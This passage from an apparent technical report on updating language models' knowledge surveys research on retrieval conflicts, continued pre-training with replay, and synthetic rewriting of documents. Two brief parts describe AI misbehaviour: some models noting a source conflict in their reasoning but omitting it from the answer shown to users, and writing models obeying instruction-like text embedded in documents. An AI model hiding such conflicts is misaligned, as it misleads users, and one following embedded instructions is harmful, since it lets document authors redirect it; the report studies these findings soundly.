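Most of those errors involved questions where the search had also found an outdated statement. To isolate the effect, Poikarayil and colleagues took 74 such questions and gave the model four statements for each, made up of the current one and three unrelated ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question correctly. When they replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one, its accuracy fell to 44.6%. Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model, fell from 100% to 87.8%. In every new error, the models gave the outdated answer, although the prompt said that higher-numbered statements were newer.

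However, the "current" facts in this test were invented. One said that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the "outdated" statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. The models may have favored the old statements because those matched their training. The same could happen with a real change, since a model has usually learned the old fact. A company can avoid much of the problem by deleting or clearly marking outdated documents, but it can't do that for the web.

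Sometimes the page disagrees only with what the model learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions, with pages that were either correct or altered to contain an error. When only the page was right, the models kept their own wrong answer 4% to 7% of the time. This is encouraging for updating, since a correct page usually replaces an outdated answer. But when only the model's own answer was right, the models followed the page 31% to 63% of the time, so an incorrect page often replaces a correct answer.

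The models were less likely to adopt implausible values. Without the page, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine in agitated patients was 20 mg. It switched to 30 mg when the page contained that figure, which is correct, and to 45 mg when the page contained that error, but it kept its original answer when the page contained 300 mg. A model might also fail to adopt a real change that looked like a typing error.

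Newer models still have this problem. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) took questions in health, psychology and economics that five recent models could reliably answer, and gave the models documents arguing for a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer in most cases, with GPT-5.4 and Claude doing so least often. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation shown to the user.

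In other experiments, models have held to their original answers much more often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments with very different results. In one, researchers only swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their original answer 47% of the time. In the other, researchers supplied fluent text written to support the new answer, and models gave that answer 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, which suggests that a full, well-written document will change a model's answer more reliably than a bare corrected fact.

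*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports experiments in which retrieved text was less likely to change a model's answer about facts that change regularly than about facts that never change. This is a drawback for supplying knowledge with the question, because facts that change regularly most need updating.

### Wrong answers about voting in 2026

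Chatbots sometimes get changing facts wrong, such as the details of how and when to vote. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, before the US midterm elections, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

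The services were less helpful in Spanish. From September the researchers also asked Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. On voting, 32% of the attempts in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When the Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

Gardner doesn't identify what caused the wrong answers, so old training data may not be to blame. Across the whole study, the answers had about ten citations each, so the services were often drawing on web pages, and those pages could be the problem. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that voting rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. A search could therefore easily return a page for the wrong place or year. Michael Pomante,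 a researcher at the States United Democracy Center, says that chatbots often rely on crowdsourced websites instead of official ones. A newly trained model that read the same pages could make the same mistakes.

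## The case for continuing to train the same model

A year after a training run ends, most of what the model learned is still true. Canberra is still the capital of Australia, and grammar and algebra haven't changed. A developer that retrains from scratch pays to teach the model all of this again. Continued pre-training starts from the old weights, so the developer pays mainly to train on the new text.

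In the earlier example of a $1.8 million run, the new 1% of the text accounted for about $18,000. If the developer trains the old model on that 1% plus an equal amount of old text to limit forgetting, the update costs about $36,000, or 2% of a full run.

The old weights also make new text easier to learn. Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, took a model with 410 million parameters that had already trained on 300 billion tokens of a text collection called the Pile. They trained it further on SlimPajama, a newer collection of about the same size, and trained a second model on SlimPajama alone, starting from random weights. The older model ended up better at predicting SlimPajama text, although both had trained on the same amount of it. (This doesn't show that continued training beats retraining on both collections together, which would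 be the fairer rival.)

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that models trained on older web text do worse on newer text than models trained on newer text do on older text. One likely reason is that newer pages still repeat old facts, whereas a page can't include facts that emerged after it was written.

### Raising and lowering the learning rate

At each step of training, the program changes every weight by a small amount:

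new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. (Real training programs use a refinement of this rule that also takes recent gradients into account.)

Each gradient comes from a small sample of text, so it is partly noise. Large steps are useful early on, when the weights are random and there is a long way to go. Later they keep pushing the weights past their best values, and smaller steps let them settle. Developers therefore raise the learning rate quickly at the start, which they call warm-up, and then lower it, often along half a cosine wave:

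η(s) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) (1 + cos(πs/S))

*TiC-LM* (Li et al.) lowered the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.00003 during its initial training run, so the last steps were a hundredth the size of the largest ones.

A finished model therefore learns slowly if training resumes at the final learning rate. Gupta and colleagues tested raising the rate again, which they call re-warming, and then lowering it again. The loss rose at first on both the old and the new text. By the end, the re-warmed models predicted the new text better than a model trained at a constant rate. But the constant-rate model did better for the first 100 billion tokens, so re-warming may not help in a smaller update.

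A higher peak learning rate made the model better on the new text and worse on the old. The new text caused only part of the damage. When Gupta and colleagues re-warmed the model and trained it on 50 billion more tokens from the Pile itself, its loss on the Pile still rose and didn't fully recover. Large steps evidently undo some of the convergence from the end of the original run, whatever the text.

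In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate and then lowering it again increases both learning and forgetting. To reduce the forgetting, they tested replay, which mixes old training data into the update. Most later work starts from the recipe in these two papers, which is to raise the rate, lower it again and replay old text.

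Ibrahim and colleagues also proposed "infinite" schedules, which avoid re-warming by never dropping the learning rate very low in the main run. To release a model, the developer copies the weights and lowers the rate only while training the copy. The next update resumes from the main run.

### What replay does

A training step on a new page can help or harm the model's predictions on an old page. If g_new and g_old are the gradients for the two pages, a small step on the new page changes the loss on the old one by about

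−η (g_new · g_old)

Training on a new page also changes the model's loss on an old page. That loss falls if the gradients for the two pages point in similar directions (a positive dot product) and rises if they conflict (a negative one). Replay mixes old pages into each step, so an update corrects for these increases in the same way as a training run on shuffled text.

A developer has to decide how much old text to use and how to divide it among years. Li and colleagues used a simple rule. If an update has a budget of B tokens and the model has reached its t-th month of data, then

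tokens from the current month = α × B

tokens from each earlier month = (1 − α) × B / (t − 1)

The developer chooses α, the share of each update's tokens that comes from the newest month. In the researchers' larger runs, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens (B). With α = ½, the last update drew about 1.46 billion tokens from the newest of the 114 months and about 13 million from each of the 113 earlier months. The researchers also tried α = 1/t, which gives every month the same amount, so the newest month supplied only about 26 million tokens in the last update.

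### Eleven years of monthly updates

Li and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Washington, tested the recipe on 114 monthly crawls of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They ran more than 150 experiments with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl and then on the other crawls one at a time, as if each had just come out. Each run used 220 or 440 billion tokens in total.

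Li and colleagues also had to find a new peak for the learning rate. Gupta and colleagues had raised it to about its original level, but for monthly updates the best fixed peak was 0.0001, one-thirtieth of the peak in the initial run. Li and colleagues suspect the difference comes from having many small updates instead of one or two large ones. They also tried lowering the peak with each update.

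The comparison is with seven models trained from scratch, about one every two years, each on all the crawls available by then. Together, these seven used 1.16 trillion tokens. In the table, zero is the loss of the last retrained model, from July 2024, and lower is better. A loss 0.08 higher means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token was about 8% lower. All the models have 3 billion parameters.

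| Method | Total tokens | Gap on older months | Gap on the current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only, fixed peak | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| New text only, falling ceiling | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Half replay, fixed peak | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half replay, falling ceiling | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal replay of all months, fixed peak | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 |
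| Half replay, falling ceiling | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| Seven retrained models | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Models trained without replaying older data learned the newest month best but forgot the most. With half the training data drawn from earlier months and a peak learning rate that fell over successive updates, the 440-billion-token run nearly matched the retrained models on older months and beat them on the current month, using 2.6 times less computation. Its advantage on current text came partly from being updated with every crawl, whereas a retrained model could be almost two years old before it was replaced.

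The figure of 2.6 depends on how often the developer would otherwise retrain. The last retrained model used only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the whole continued run, so a developer that needed only the July 2024 model would have done better to train it from scratch. With the same 220 billion tokens, the continued model also did worse on both measures. The saving comes from reusing one model many times. A developer that already had the continued model in January 2023 needed at most 18 more monthly updates to reach July 2024, or about 53 billion tokens including replay, which is about a quarter of what retraining took.

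The experiment was inexpensive. All the updates in a 440-billion-token run took about 4,500 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $7,000 to $14,000 at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

Retraining kept a small lead in general ability. On 22 standard tests, the last retrained model averaged 50.6, the best continued model 50.1, and the model from the first crawl 48.5. Heavy use of 2013 text at the start could explain why the continued model scored lower than the retrained one, since a model that began the same way and then trained on all the remaining months together scored 49.9.

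The best evidence that old facts survive an update came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues measured how well the models predicted proper nouns in passages that had changed and passages that hadn't. Models without replay did nearly as well as those with it, even on the unchanged passages. Their predictions for a given month of Wikipedia were often most accurate years after they had trained on that month's crawl. A model can apparently forget the style and formatting of 2014 web pages but keep the facts, because newer pages repeat them.

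### Penalties in place of old text

A developer could also try to protect old knowledge by adding a penalty to the loss instead of replaying old text. Li and colleagues tested two well-known penalties.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for earlier text:

total loss = loss on new text + λ Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i,old is its value before the update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is an estimate of the weight's Fisher information, which is large if small changes to the weight strongly affect predictions on older months. When F_i is large, the penalty keeps the weight close to its old value, while less important weights can change more freely.

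Learning without forgetting (LwF) lets the weights change but penalizes changes in the model's output. The penalty, which is added to the training loss, is the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before the update and its output probabilities during training. Eyuboglu and colleagues used the same measure to train Cartridges.

On the web crawls, LwF made no measurable difference at the chosen strength, and stronger versions made every result worse. EWC reduced the gap on older months from 0.082 to 0.055 but raised the gap on the current month from −0.011 to 0.011. Half replay did better on both, with a gap of 0.007 on each. A penalty can only keep the model near its old state, while replaying old pages also lets it relearn what it has lost. Both penalties took about 30% more computing time, although Li and colleagues warn that their implementations may not be efficient.

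### Subjects where replay hurts

Replay reduced forgetting on the web as a whole but made the models worse in some fast-changing subjects. Li and colleagues tested the models on the documentation of two programming libraries, PyTorch and NumPy, and on programming questions from Stack Overflow and mathematics questions from a sister site. The table shows gaps for test material from about the same time as each model, again relative to the model retrained in July 2024. The continued models all used 440 billion tokens and a fixed peak.

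| Test | No replay | Half replay | Equal replay of all months | Seven retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |

PyTorch came out in 2016, so replaying crawls from 2013 to 2015 used up tokens on pages that couldn't mention it. Programming questions also date quickly as tools change. NumPy is much older, and the models without replay improved on it until 2016 and then began to forget it. Mathematical proofs don't go out of date, and the most useful crawls for mathematics were from before February 2016.

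No single share of old text suits every subject. Li and colleagues suggest giving about half the training budget, or slightly more, to the current month, a compromise that avoids very bad results on any subject. A developer could presumably do better by replaying more old text for mathematics and less for programming, but Li and colleagues leave adjusting replay in this way to future work. They also tried giving recent months more weight than distant ones, but this was usually no better than giving the current month a fixed 70% share.

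The TiC-LM benchmark grew out of TiC-CLIP, a 2024 project by Garg and colleagues on models that learn to match images with text. TiC-CLIP found that existing models of this kind also get worse on newer data, and it recommended replaying data from all periods equally. TiC-LM has about ten times as many updates, so equal shares leave much less room for new data, which probably explains why its recommendation differs.

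### How much replay is worth its cost

In TiC-LM, old text replaced new text within a fixed budget. A developer that wants to use all its new text needs extra computation to replay old text as well. If a share r of each batch is old text, the update needs 1/(1 − r) times as much computation as it would without replay, or 1.33 times as much for 25% replay and twice as much for 50%.

The developer could spend that money on a larger model instead. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) compared the two options in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They trained models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each, and added Arabic and Japanese to the sequence in a second test. Replay at 25% was a better use of computation than a larger model, but raising it from 25% to 50%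 was a worse one. A larger model also costs more to run each time it answers a question, while replay adds no cost after training.

Abbes and colleagues also combined replay with a method that favors changes useful for both old and new text. After every 500 batches, the method keeps only a tenth of the change those batches made to the weights. This adds almost no computation and made learning more stable. But switching from English to French is a far bigger change than adding one month of new web pages, so the best amount of replay for a routine update may be lower than 25%.

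Replay may even help a model learn the new material. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that mixing in general web text improved a small model's performance on the target subject itself. The models had 150 million parameters and were trained on only 4 million tokens of target text, so it's unclear whether this holds for large updates.

### Spaced repetition

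Most replay methods choose old pages at random, which wastes time on pages the model still predicts well. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts a method for scheduling flashcards. The training program keeps a record for each piece of text, old or new. When a piece comes up, the program scores the model's recall from 0 to 5 based on how well it predicts the text. A score below 3 brings the piece back at the next step. Otherwise, the wait is 1 step the first time and 6 the second, and each later wait is the previous one times a multiplier that starts at 2.5. A piece that keeps scoring 4 therefore returns after successive waits of 1, 6, 15 and 38 steps. Higher scores raise the multiplier and lower ones reduce it.

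Atreya and colleagues compared ways to update a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using old and new versions of Wikipedia. Before the update, the model's accuracy on the old material was 50.2%. It fell to 43.0% after training on new text alone and to 46.2% with random replay, but rose to 51.6% with spaced repetition. Spaced repetition took 3.5% longer than random replay.

The most surprising result was in grade-school mathematics, which was unrelated to the update. The model scored 77.6% before the update, 38.8% after training on new text alone, 6.8% with random replay, and 76.7% with spaced repetition.

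Random replay probably doesn't usually do this much harm. If it did, most of the recipe in this section would be doubtful. In TiC-LM, replay left the general test scores about the same or slightly higher. Atreya and colleagues trained each version only once and, unlike TiC-LM, started from a model that had already learned to act as an assistant. Their replayed text also came from Wikipedia instead of Llama's own training data, so it may have contained little to protect the model's arithmetic.

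The benefit of spaced repetition also depends heavily on the settings. On a smaller model, accuracy on old material was 49.6% when old text made up 20% of the training, but 23.6% at 5% and 23.4% at 35%. With a good method, accuracy would normally fall more gradually as the settings changed. Guessing on four-option questions would give 25%, but some of the small model's scores were as low as 11.7%, so the test may partly measure whether the model still answers in the right format. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also times replay by a forgetting curve, so the idea has support from more than one team, but it needs a test at the scale of TiC-LM.

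### Training in date order

In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) question whether shuffling text from all years together is an advantage for recent facts, as assumed in the case for a new model. They trained two models with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens each. One was trained on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order, and the other on crawls from 2020 to 2024 in random order. The two models did about equally well on general tests.

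The next questions were about facts that change, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020 but scored only slightly above that on 2024, although its training text included that year. The date-ordered model scored 38.6% on 2024 and 32.4% on 2020. Its 2025 crawls gave it an advantage on 2024, since web pages keep discussing the previous year. But each of its earlier versions also did best on the year before its own data ended.

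Old pages outweigh new ones when the training data is shuffled, whereas training in date order puts the newest pages last, so they override older ones. Date order may also make a model easier to update. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) reports that small models pre-trained in date order needed 59.5 further steps to give a replacement fact a probability of at least one half, compared with 99.5 for models trained on shuffled data.

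Continued training makes the model forget older facts, and replay didn't solve this. When Fabre and colleagues mixed equal amounts of 2020 and 2025 text into the last phase of training, the model recovered a little on old facts but got worse on 2021 to 2025. Averaging the weights of the yearly versions didn't work either. These results seem to conflict with TiC-LM, where replay did little harm, but the two studies differ. Fabre and colleagues tested facts that had changed, so the old and new answers competed directly, while most of the text in a web crawl has no competing version. They also added replay only at the end of the run, while TiC-LM used it in every update.

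### What the developer still needs

The largest models in these experiments have 6 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Larger models may forget less, since forgetting was slightly milder in TiC-LM's 3-billion-parameter models than in its 1-billion-parameter ones. But no public experiment of this kind shows that a frontier model can go through a hundred updates.

The main evidence is also prediction loss, and a low loss on a page about a new law doesn't guarantee that the model can answer a client's question about it. Li and colleagues wrote question-and-answer tests for Wikipedia facts, but their models did so poorly that the results were mostly noise. The models they tested also hadn't been trained as assistants. A developer that updates a base model has to repeat that training or find a way to carry it over. The mathematics scores from Atreya and colleagues suggest what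 can happen when a developer updates an assistant directly instead.

Replay also requires the developer to keep its old data. Disk space is cheap, and Abbes and colleagues stored everything. Keeping the data legally is harder, because licenses expire and people can ask a company to delete their data. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists privacy as an unresolved problem for replay and notes that penalty methods can work without stored examples. This is the main attraction of penalty methods, despite their weak results in TiC-LM.

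A hospital with an open-weight model can replay public web text in place of the original training data, but it has too little new text for this method. Each of TiC-LM's larger updates used billions of tokens. The hospital may have a few hundred documents, and plain continued training works badly on collections that small.

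## The case for rewriting new material before training on it

A hospital with only a few hundred documents can have a language model rewrite each one as hundreds of explanations, questions and comparisons that state the same facts in different ways. The hospital then trains on this much larger body of text instead of the originals.

### Why one mention isn't enough

Take an invented passage from a company manual:

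> The Alto 3 pump uses the F-20 filter. Replace the F-20 every 90 days. If the red light stays on after a filter change, call the service desk in Leeds.

Training on this passage raises the probability of "90" after the words "Replace the F-20 every". But a customer is more likely to ask whether a pump bought four months ago needs any attention, and the training does little to connect that question with the number. Repeating the passage mainly makes the model better at reciting it. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on descriptions of 24 fictitious companies. Its loss on questions about the companies stopped falling within seven passes through the text, then rose sharply.

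Common facts don't have this problem because the web states them on many pages, in different words. The order of the words varies too, which helps with the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. A model needs hundreds to thousands of different statements of a fact to learn it, according to *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024).

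### EntiGraph

Yang and colleagues at Stanford had a model rephrase documents repeatedly and found that extra paraphrases soon added little. Their alternative, EntiGraph, uses two prompts to draw variety from the document's contents.

The first asks the writing model to list the document's entities, such as people, places and concepts. For the manual, these might be the Alto 3, the F-20 filter, the red light and the Leeds service desk. The second prompt supplies the document again with two or three of the entities and asks how they relate. A document with n entities has

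n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triplets

The manual's four entities form six pairs and four triplets, so writing one text for each gives ten new texts. Thirty entities would give 4,495. The manual never mentions the pump and the service desk in the same sentence, but the text for that pair might read, "An Alto 3 owner who has fitted a new F-20 and still sees the red light should call Leeds."

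This adds no information, so it may seem odd that it helps. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which a document is a set of links between entities. Training on the original teaches only the links it states, here pump to filter and filter to desk. Each generated text picks two entities, follows a chain of stated links between them if there is one, and adds the missing shortcut, here pump to desk. After t texts, the share of all possible links that the model knows is about

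p + C (1 − Σ_k μ(k) (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share that the source states, and C is the further share that a reader could deduce. Some deducible links are easier to reach than others, so the formula puts them into groups. Group k contains a fraction μ(k) of the deducible links, and each new text has a chance a_k of adding any given link in that group. The total starts at p and levels off at p + C, because rewriting can't teach a fact that doesn't follow from the document.

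The main experiment used QuALITY, a reading test based on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 455 million tokens of text from them, then trained Llama 3 8B on that text and some replayed web text. They tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions that named the article but didn't include it. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% with retrieval, so training gave 80% of the gain that retrieval did. Accuracy rose log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the generated text added about the same number of points, and it hadn't leveled off at 455 million tokens. Training on the original articles instead lowered accuracy below 39.5%.

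GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger than Llama 3 8B, so it might have passed on some of its own ability. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), tests this by having Llama 3.1 8B write the texts instead. Accuracy was lower at every size but rose at the same rate, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the variety of the text. EntiGraph also worked on 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, raising accuracy from 48.3% to 53.9%.

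### Active Reading

EntiGraph writes about every document in the same way. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) instead had the model choose how to study each one. The model first reads a document and proposes strategies for learning it, such as a timeline for a history article, or a maintenance calendar or a set of customer questions for the pump manual. It then applies each strategy separately, and the results become training text. One version also tells the model what kind of test it will be given.

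Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words for each rewriting method. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia. FinanceBench has questions about companies' financial filings, and some only require finding a figure or statement. All scores are percentages.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, all | FinanceBench, look-up only |
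|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 | 43.9 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 26.8 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, told about the test | 66.3 | 25.2 | 61.5 |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 | 84.7 |

On SimpleWikiQA, training with Active Reading matched giving the small base model the document in its prompt. This is a weak baseline, because the small model wasn't good at answering from documents. A 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 90.6% with the same documents. On FinanceBench, even the small model did far better with the document in its prompt than after any kind of training, especially on questions that also required reasoning.

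Active Reading did better than generated questions even though it covered the answers to slightly fewer of the 100 test questions that Lin and colleagues checked. Its texts shared fewer phrases with one another, and the methods with more varied text generally did better.

### When more documents lower recall

The SimpleWikiQA documents make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many other articles, the model's recall of the original documents dropped substantially. The wrong answers were often plausible. For example, when asked who received a certain award in 2010, one model answered "Geoffrey Hinton", who won it in another year.

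Two changes together fixed this. Lin and colleagues raised the learning rate thirtyfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0003, so that the weights could change enough to take in more facts. That damaged older abilities, so they also raised the share of ordinary pre-training text. In the largest run, 2.5% of the training steps used the SimpleWikiQA documents, and the rest were split evenly between other rewritten articles and ordinary text. The model regained its general ability, as expected from replay. It also regained its score on SimpleWikiQA, although it trained on those documents for no more steps than in the runs that did badly. Lin and colleagues don't know why. Ordinary text may restore an ability the questions depend on, or it may make it easier to store new facts in the weights.

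They then rewrote all six million Wikipedia articles into a trillion tokens and trained a model called WikiExpert on them, along with a trillion tokens of ordinary text. WikiExpert's score on SimpleQA, the larger test from which SimpleWikiQA comes, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. Llama 3.1 405B, which is fifty times larger, scored 17.1%. On two tests of better-known facts, WikiExpert gained only two to four points and stayed well behind Llama 3.1 405B.

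WikiExpert trained on its text four times, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3.8 × 10^23 operations, more than half as many as the $1.8 million pre-training run in the earlier example. Rewriting makes a small collection learnable, but at this scale it saves little compared with training a new model.

### Simpler prompts and mixed text

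Later work casts doubt on whether the model needs to invent its own strategies. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote seven fixed prompts that ask for things like key concepts, a case study, or a discussion between two readers. With equal amounts of text from the same writing model, their prompts beat Active Reading on QuALITY, 57.0% to 51.8%. When they tested Active Reading's strategies one by one on five documents, many improved the model only slightly or not at all.

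The choice of method mattered much less on 200 Wikipedia passages. Tang and colleagues generated 4,000 times as much text as the passages contained. Models trained on text from their prompts scored 91.3%, compared with 90.3% for Active Reading, 89.6% for generated questions and 86.9% for plain rephrasing. A model given the passages in its prompt scored 91.4%. The exception was SEAL, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to reward a writing model when its text improves the trained model's answers. SEAL did best with little text but reached only 74.2% at full scale, because its writing model had learned to produce nearly the same text repeatedly.

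Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Mixed Training* that training on generated questions alone or generated documents alone stopped improving results before they matched retrieval. With equal parts of both, results kept improving up to 700 million tokens. Han and colleagues think documents mainly teach facts, while questions also teach the model how to recall them. In support of this, adding questions about medical records helped a model learn the unrelated QuALITY stories. The researchers also told the writing model to focus each document on a particular question, which made the documents more varied.

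Their full recipe beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and test. On QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.2% after training and 65.3% with retrieval. On FinanceBench, Llama did better after training (52.6% against 48.0%), but Qwen3 8B did better with retrieval (58.8% against 55.5%). That version of FinanceBench had only 150 questions, so Llama's lead amounts to about seven answers and doesn't outweigh the much larger gap that Lin and colleagues found in favor of retrieval.

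The two teams also disagree about generated questions. Han and colleagues found them more efficient than Active Reading when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the training material. Han's team suspects that Lin and colleagues got worse results from generated questions because their answers were short and had no explanations. If so, part of Active Reading's lead in the table comes from comparing it with a weak version of the question method.

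### Errors in the generated text

A writing model can add things that the source doesn't support. Given the pump manual, it might write that the red light means the filter is due, which the manual doesn't say. One such error among hundreds of correct texts probably does little harm. But if the writing model makes the same mistake every time it rewrites a sentence, the model trained on those texts will learn the mistake as thoroughly as it learns a fact.

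Yang reports a hand check of 150 sentences that EntiGraph generated from source articles. About half were subjective, such as interpretations of a story. The articles supported 94.4% of the rest, which leaves about four unsupported sentences out of 70. The researchers did the checking themselves, and the articles were fairly easy. Yang warns that a complex research paper could lead to more errors. Subjective sentences are harmless in an essay about a short story but could be a problem in a clinic's dosing rules.

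Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, examined the generated conversations that Eyuboglu and colleagues use to train Cartridges. Depending on the model and the documents, 0.6% to 13.3% of the conversations had no reliable support in the source. Using a larger model to write the conversations lowered this rate on some documents, but it was still 11.8% on one collection.

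The writing models' questions also covered only 76% to 94% of the text, and later questions kept returning to the same passages. Formatting strongly influenced which passages the questions covered. When Alimaskina and colleagues put a banner above a dull paragraph calling it the most important passage, the share of questions about it rose from 25% to 36%. Leftover web page code attracted more than half of the questions in many tests. This matters for updates because the only line that changed in a guideline may stand out the least. Assigning each question to a particular sentence reduces the problem.

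Documents can also contain text that looks like an instruction, and the models often followed it when writing answers. Filtering out such passages beforehand reduced this from 88% of cases to 13%.

Errors in generated text may be hard to remove from a model later. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that training models to reason made them more likely to repeat false statements they had produced during that training, even ones they had then corrected. Training on rewritten documents is a different process, but the finding is a reason to check the rewritten text before using it.

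### What the writing costs

If a model with M parameters writes D tokens and a model with N parameters trains on them once, Han and colleagues estimate the computation as

operations ≈ 2MD + 6ND

In their most expensive run, a 70-billion-parameter model generated 700 million tokens to train an 8-billion-parameter one. Generating the text took about 9.8 × 10^19 operations, nearly three-quarters of the total, and training took 3.4 × 10^19. Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed and price, the run would take about 150 chip-hours and cost $330. The real cost is probably higher, because generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. Even so, the price is low for 265 documents that rarely change, but a company would have to pay again for each revised document.

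Using a weaker model to write the text can reduce the cost. Tang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, which costs about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo, and slightly exceeded EntiGraph's published score on QuALITY. Training a larger model also requires less text. From their fitted curves, Han and colleagues estimate that to match retrieval, a 14-billion-parameter model needs 102 times as much text as the source contains, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times as much. The savings are mostly in writing the text, since each training token costs more in a larger model.

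Instead of writing new text, Pulivarthi and colleagues at IBM hide a different random set of input tokens on each pass through a document, but still train the model to predict the original next token. Given "Replace the ___ every", the model might have to predict "90". It almost never sees the same input twice, so it can't rely on one exact string of words. On the fictitious companies, this matched training on ten times as much paraphrased text (27.6% against 27.4%) with 15% of the computation. Both scores are low, though, and combining the two methods worked best.

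### Whether the facts were new

Lin and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because every mainstream model had already been trained on its pages several times. The SimpleWikiQA results therefore show that Active Reading can make partly learned facts easier to recall. They are weaker evidence that it would work on a manual the model has never been trained on. QuALITY is a better test because its articles are more obscure, but GPT-4 still answered 51.3% of the questions correctly without the articles, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

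*AutoDataBench* (2026) describes a cleaner design. It starts with a language model trained only on English text published before 1931 and has other AI models write training material to teach that model 1,000 later facts, 100 from each decade. A separate set of questions tests whether the model retains its earlier knowledge.

In *PASTA*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) took 128 Japanese entertainment news articles published after their model's cutoff and had another model write 200 paraphrases and 50 questions for each. They trained their model first on the paraphrases, then on the questions with their answers, and finally on pairs of answers, where it learned to prefer the correct answer over its own. The last stage is meant to suppress outdated answers. Over repeated rounds, accuracy rose from 2% to as much as 82%. Training on questions alone never got above 19% in the first five rounds.

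This is good evidence that rewriting can teach a model facts it has never seen. The score may be somewhat inflated, because the test questions were new but came from the same articles and the same kind of prompt as the training questions. The collection was also tiny, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would still recall facts as well as more articles were added.

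## The case for training only small added parts

A hospital that has rewritten its documents can train a model on them without changing the original weights. It freezes those weights and trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights. If the model then gives wrong answers about drug doses, the hospital can unload the adapter and return to the original model.

Training an adapter also takes much less hardware than full fine-tuning, which has to store a gradient and running averages of earlier gradients for every weight, often at higher precision than the weights themselves. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while training an adapter takes only slightly more. A hospital that can run an open-weight model can therefore usually train an adapter for it.

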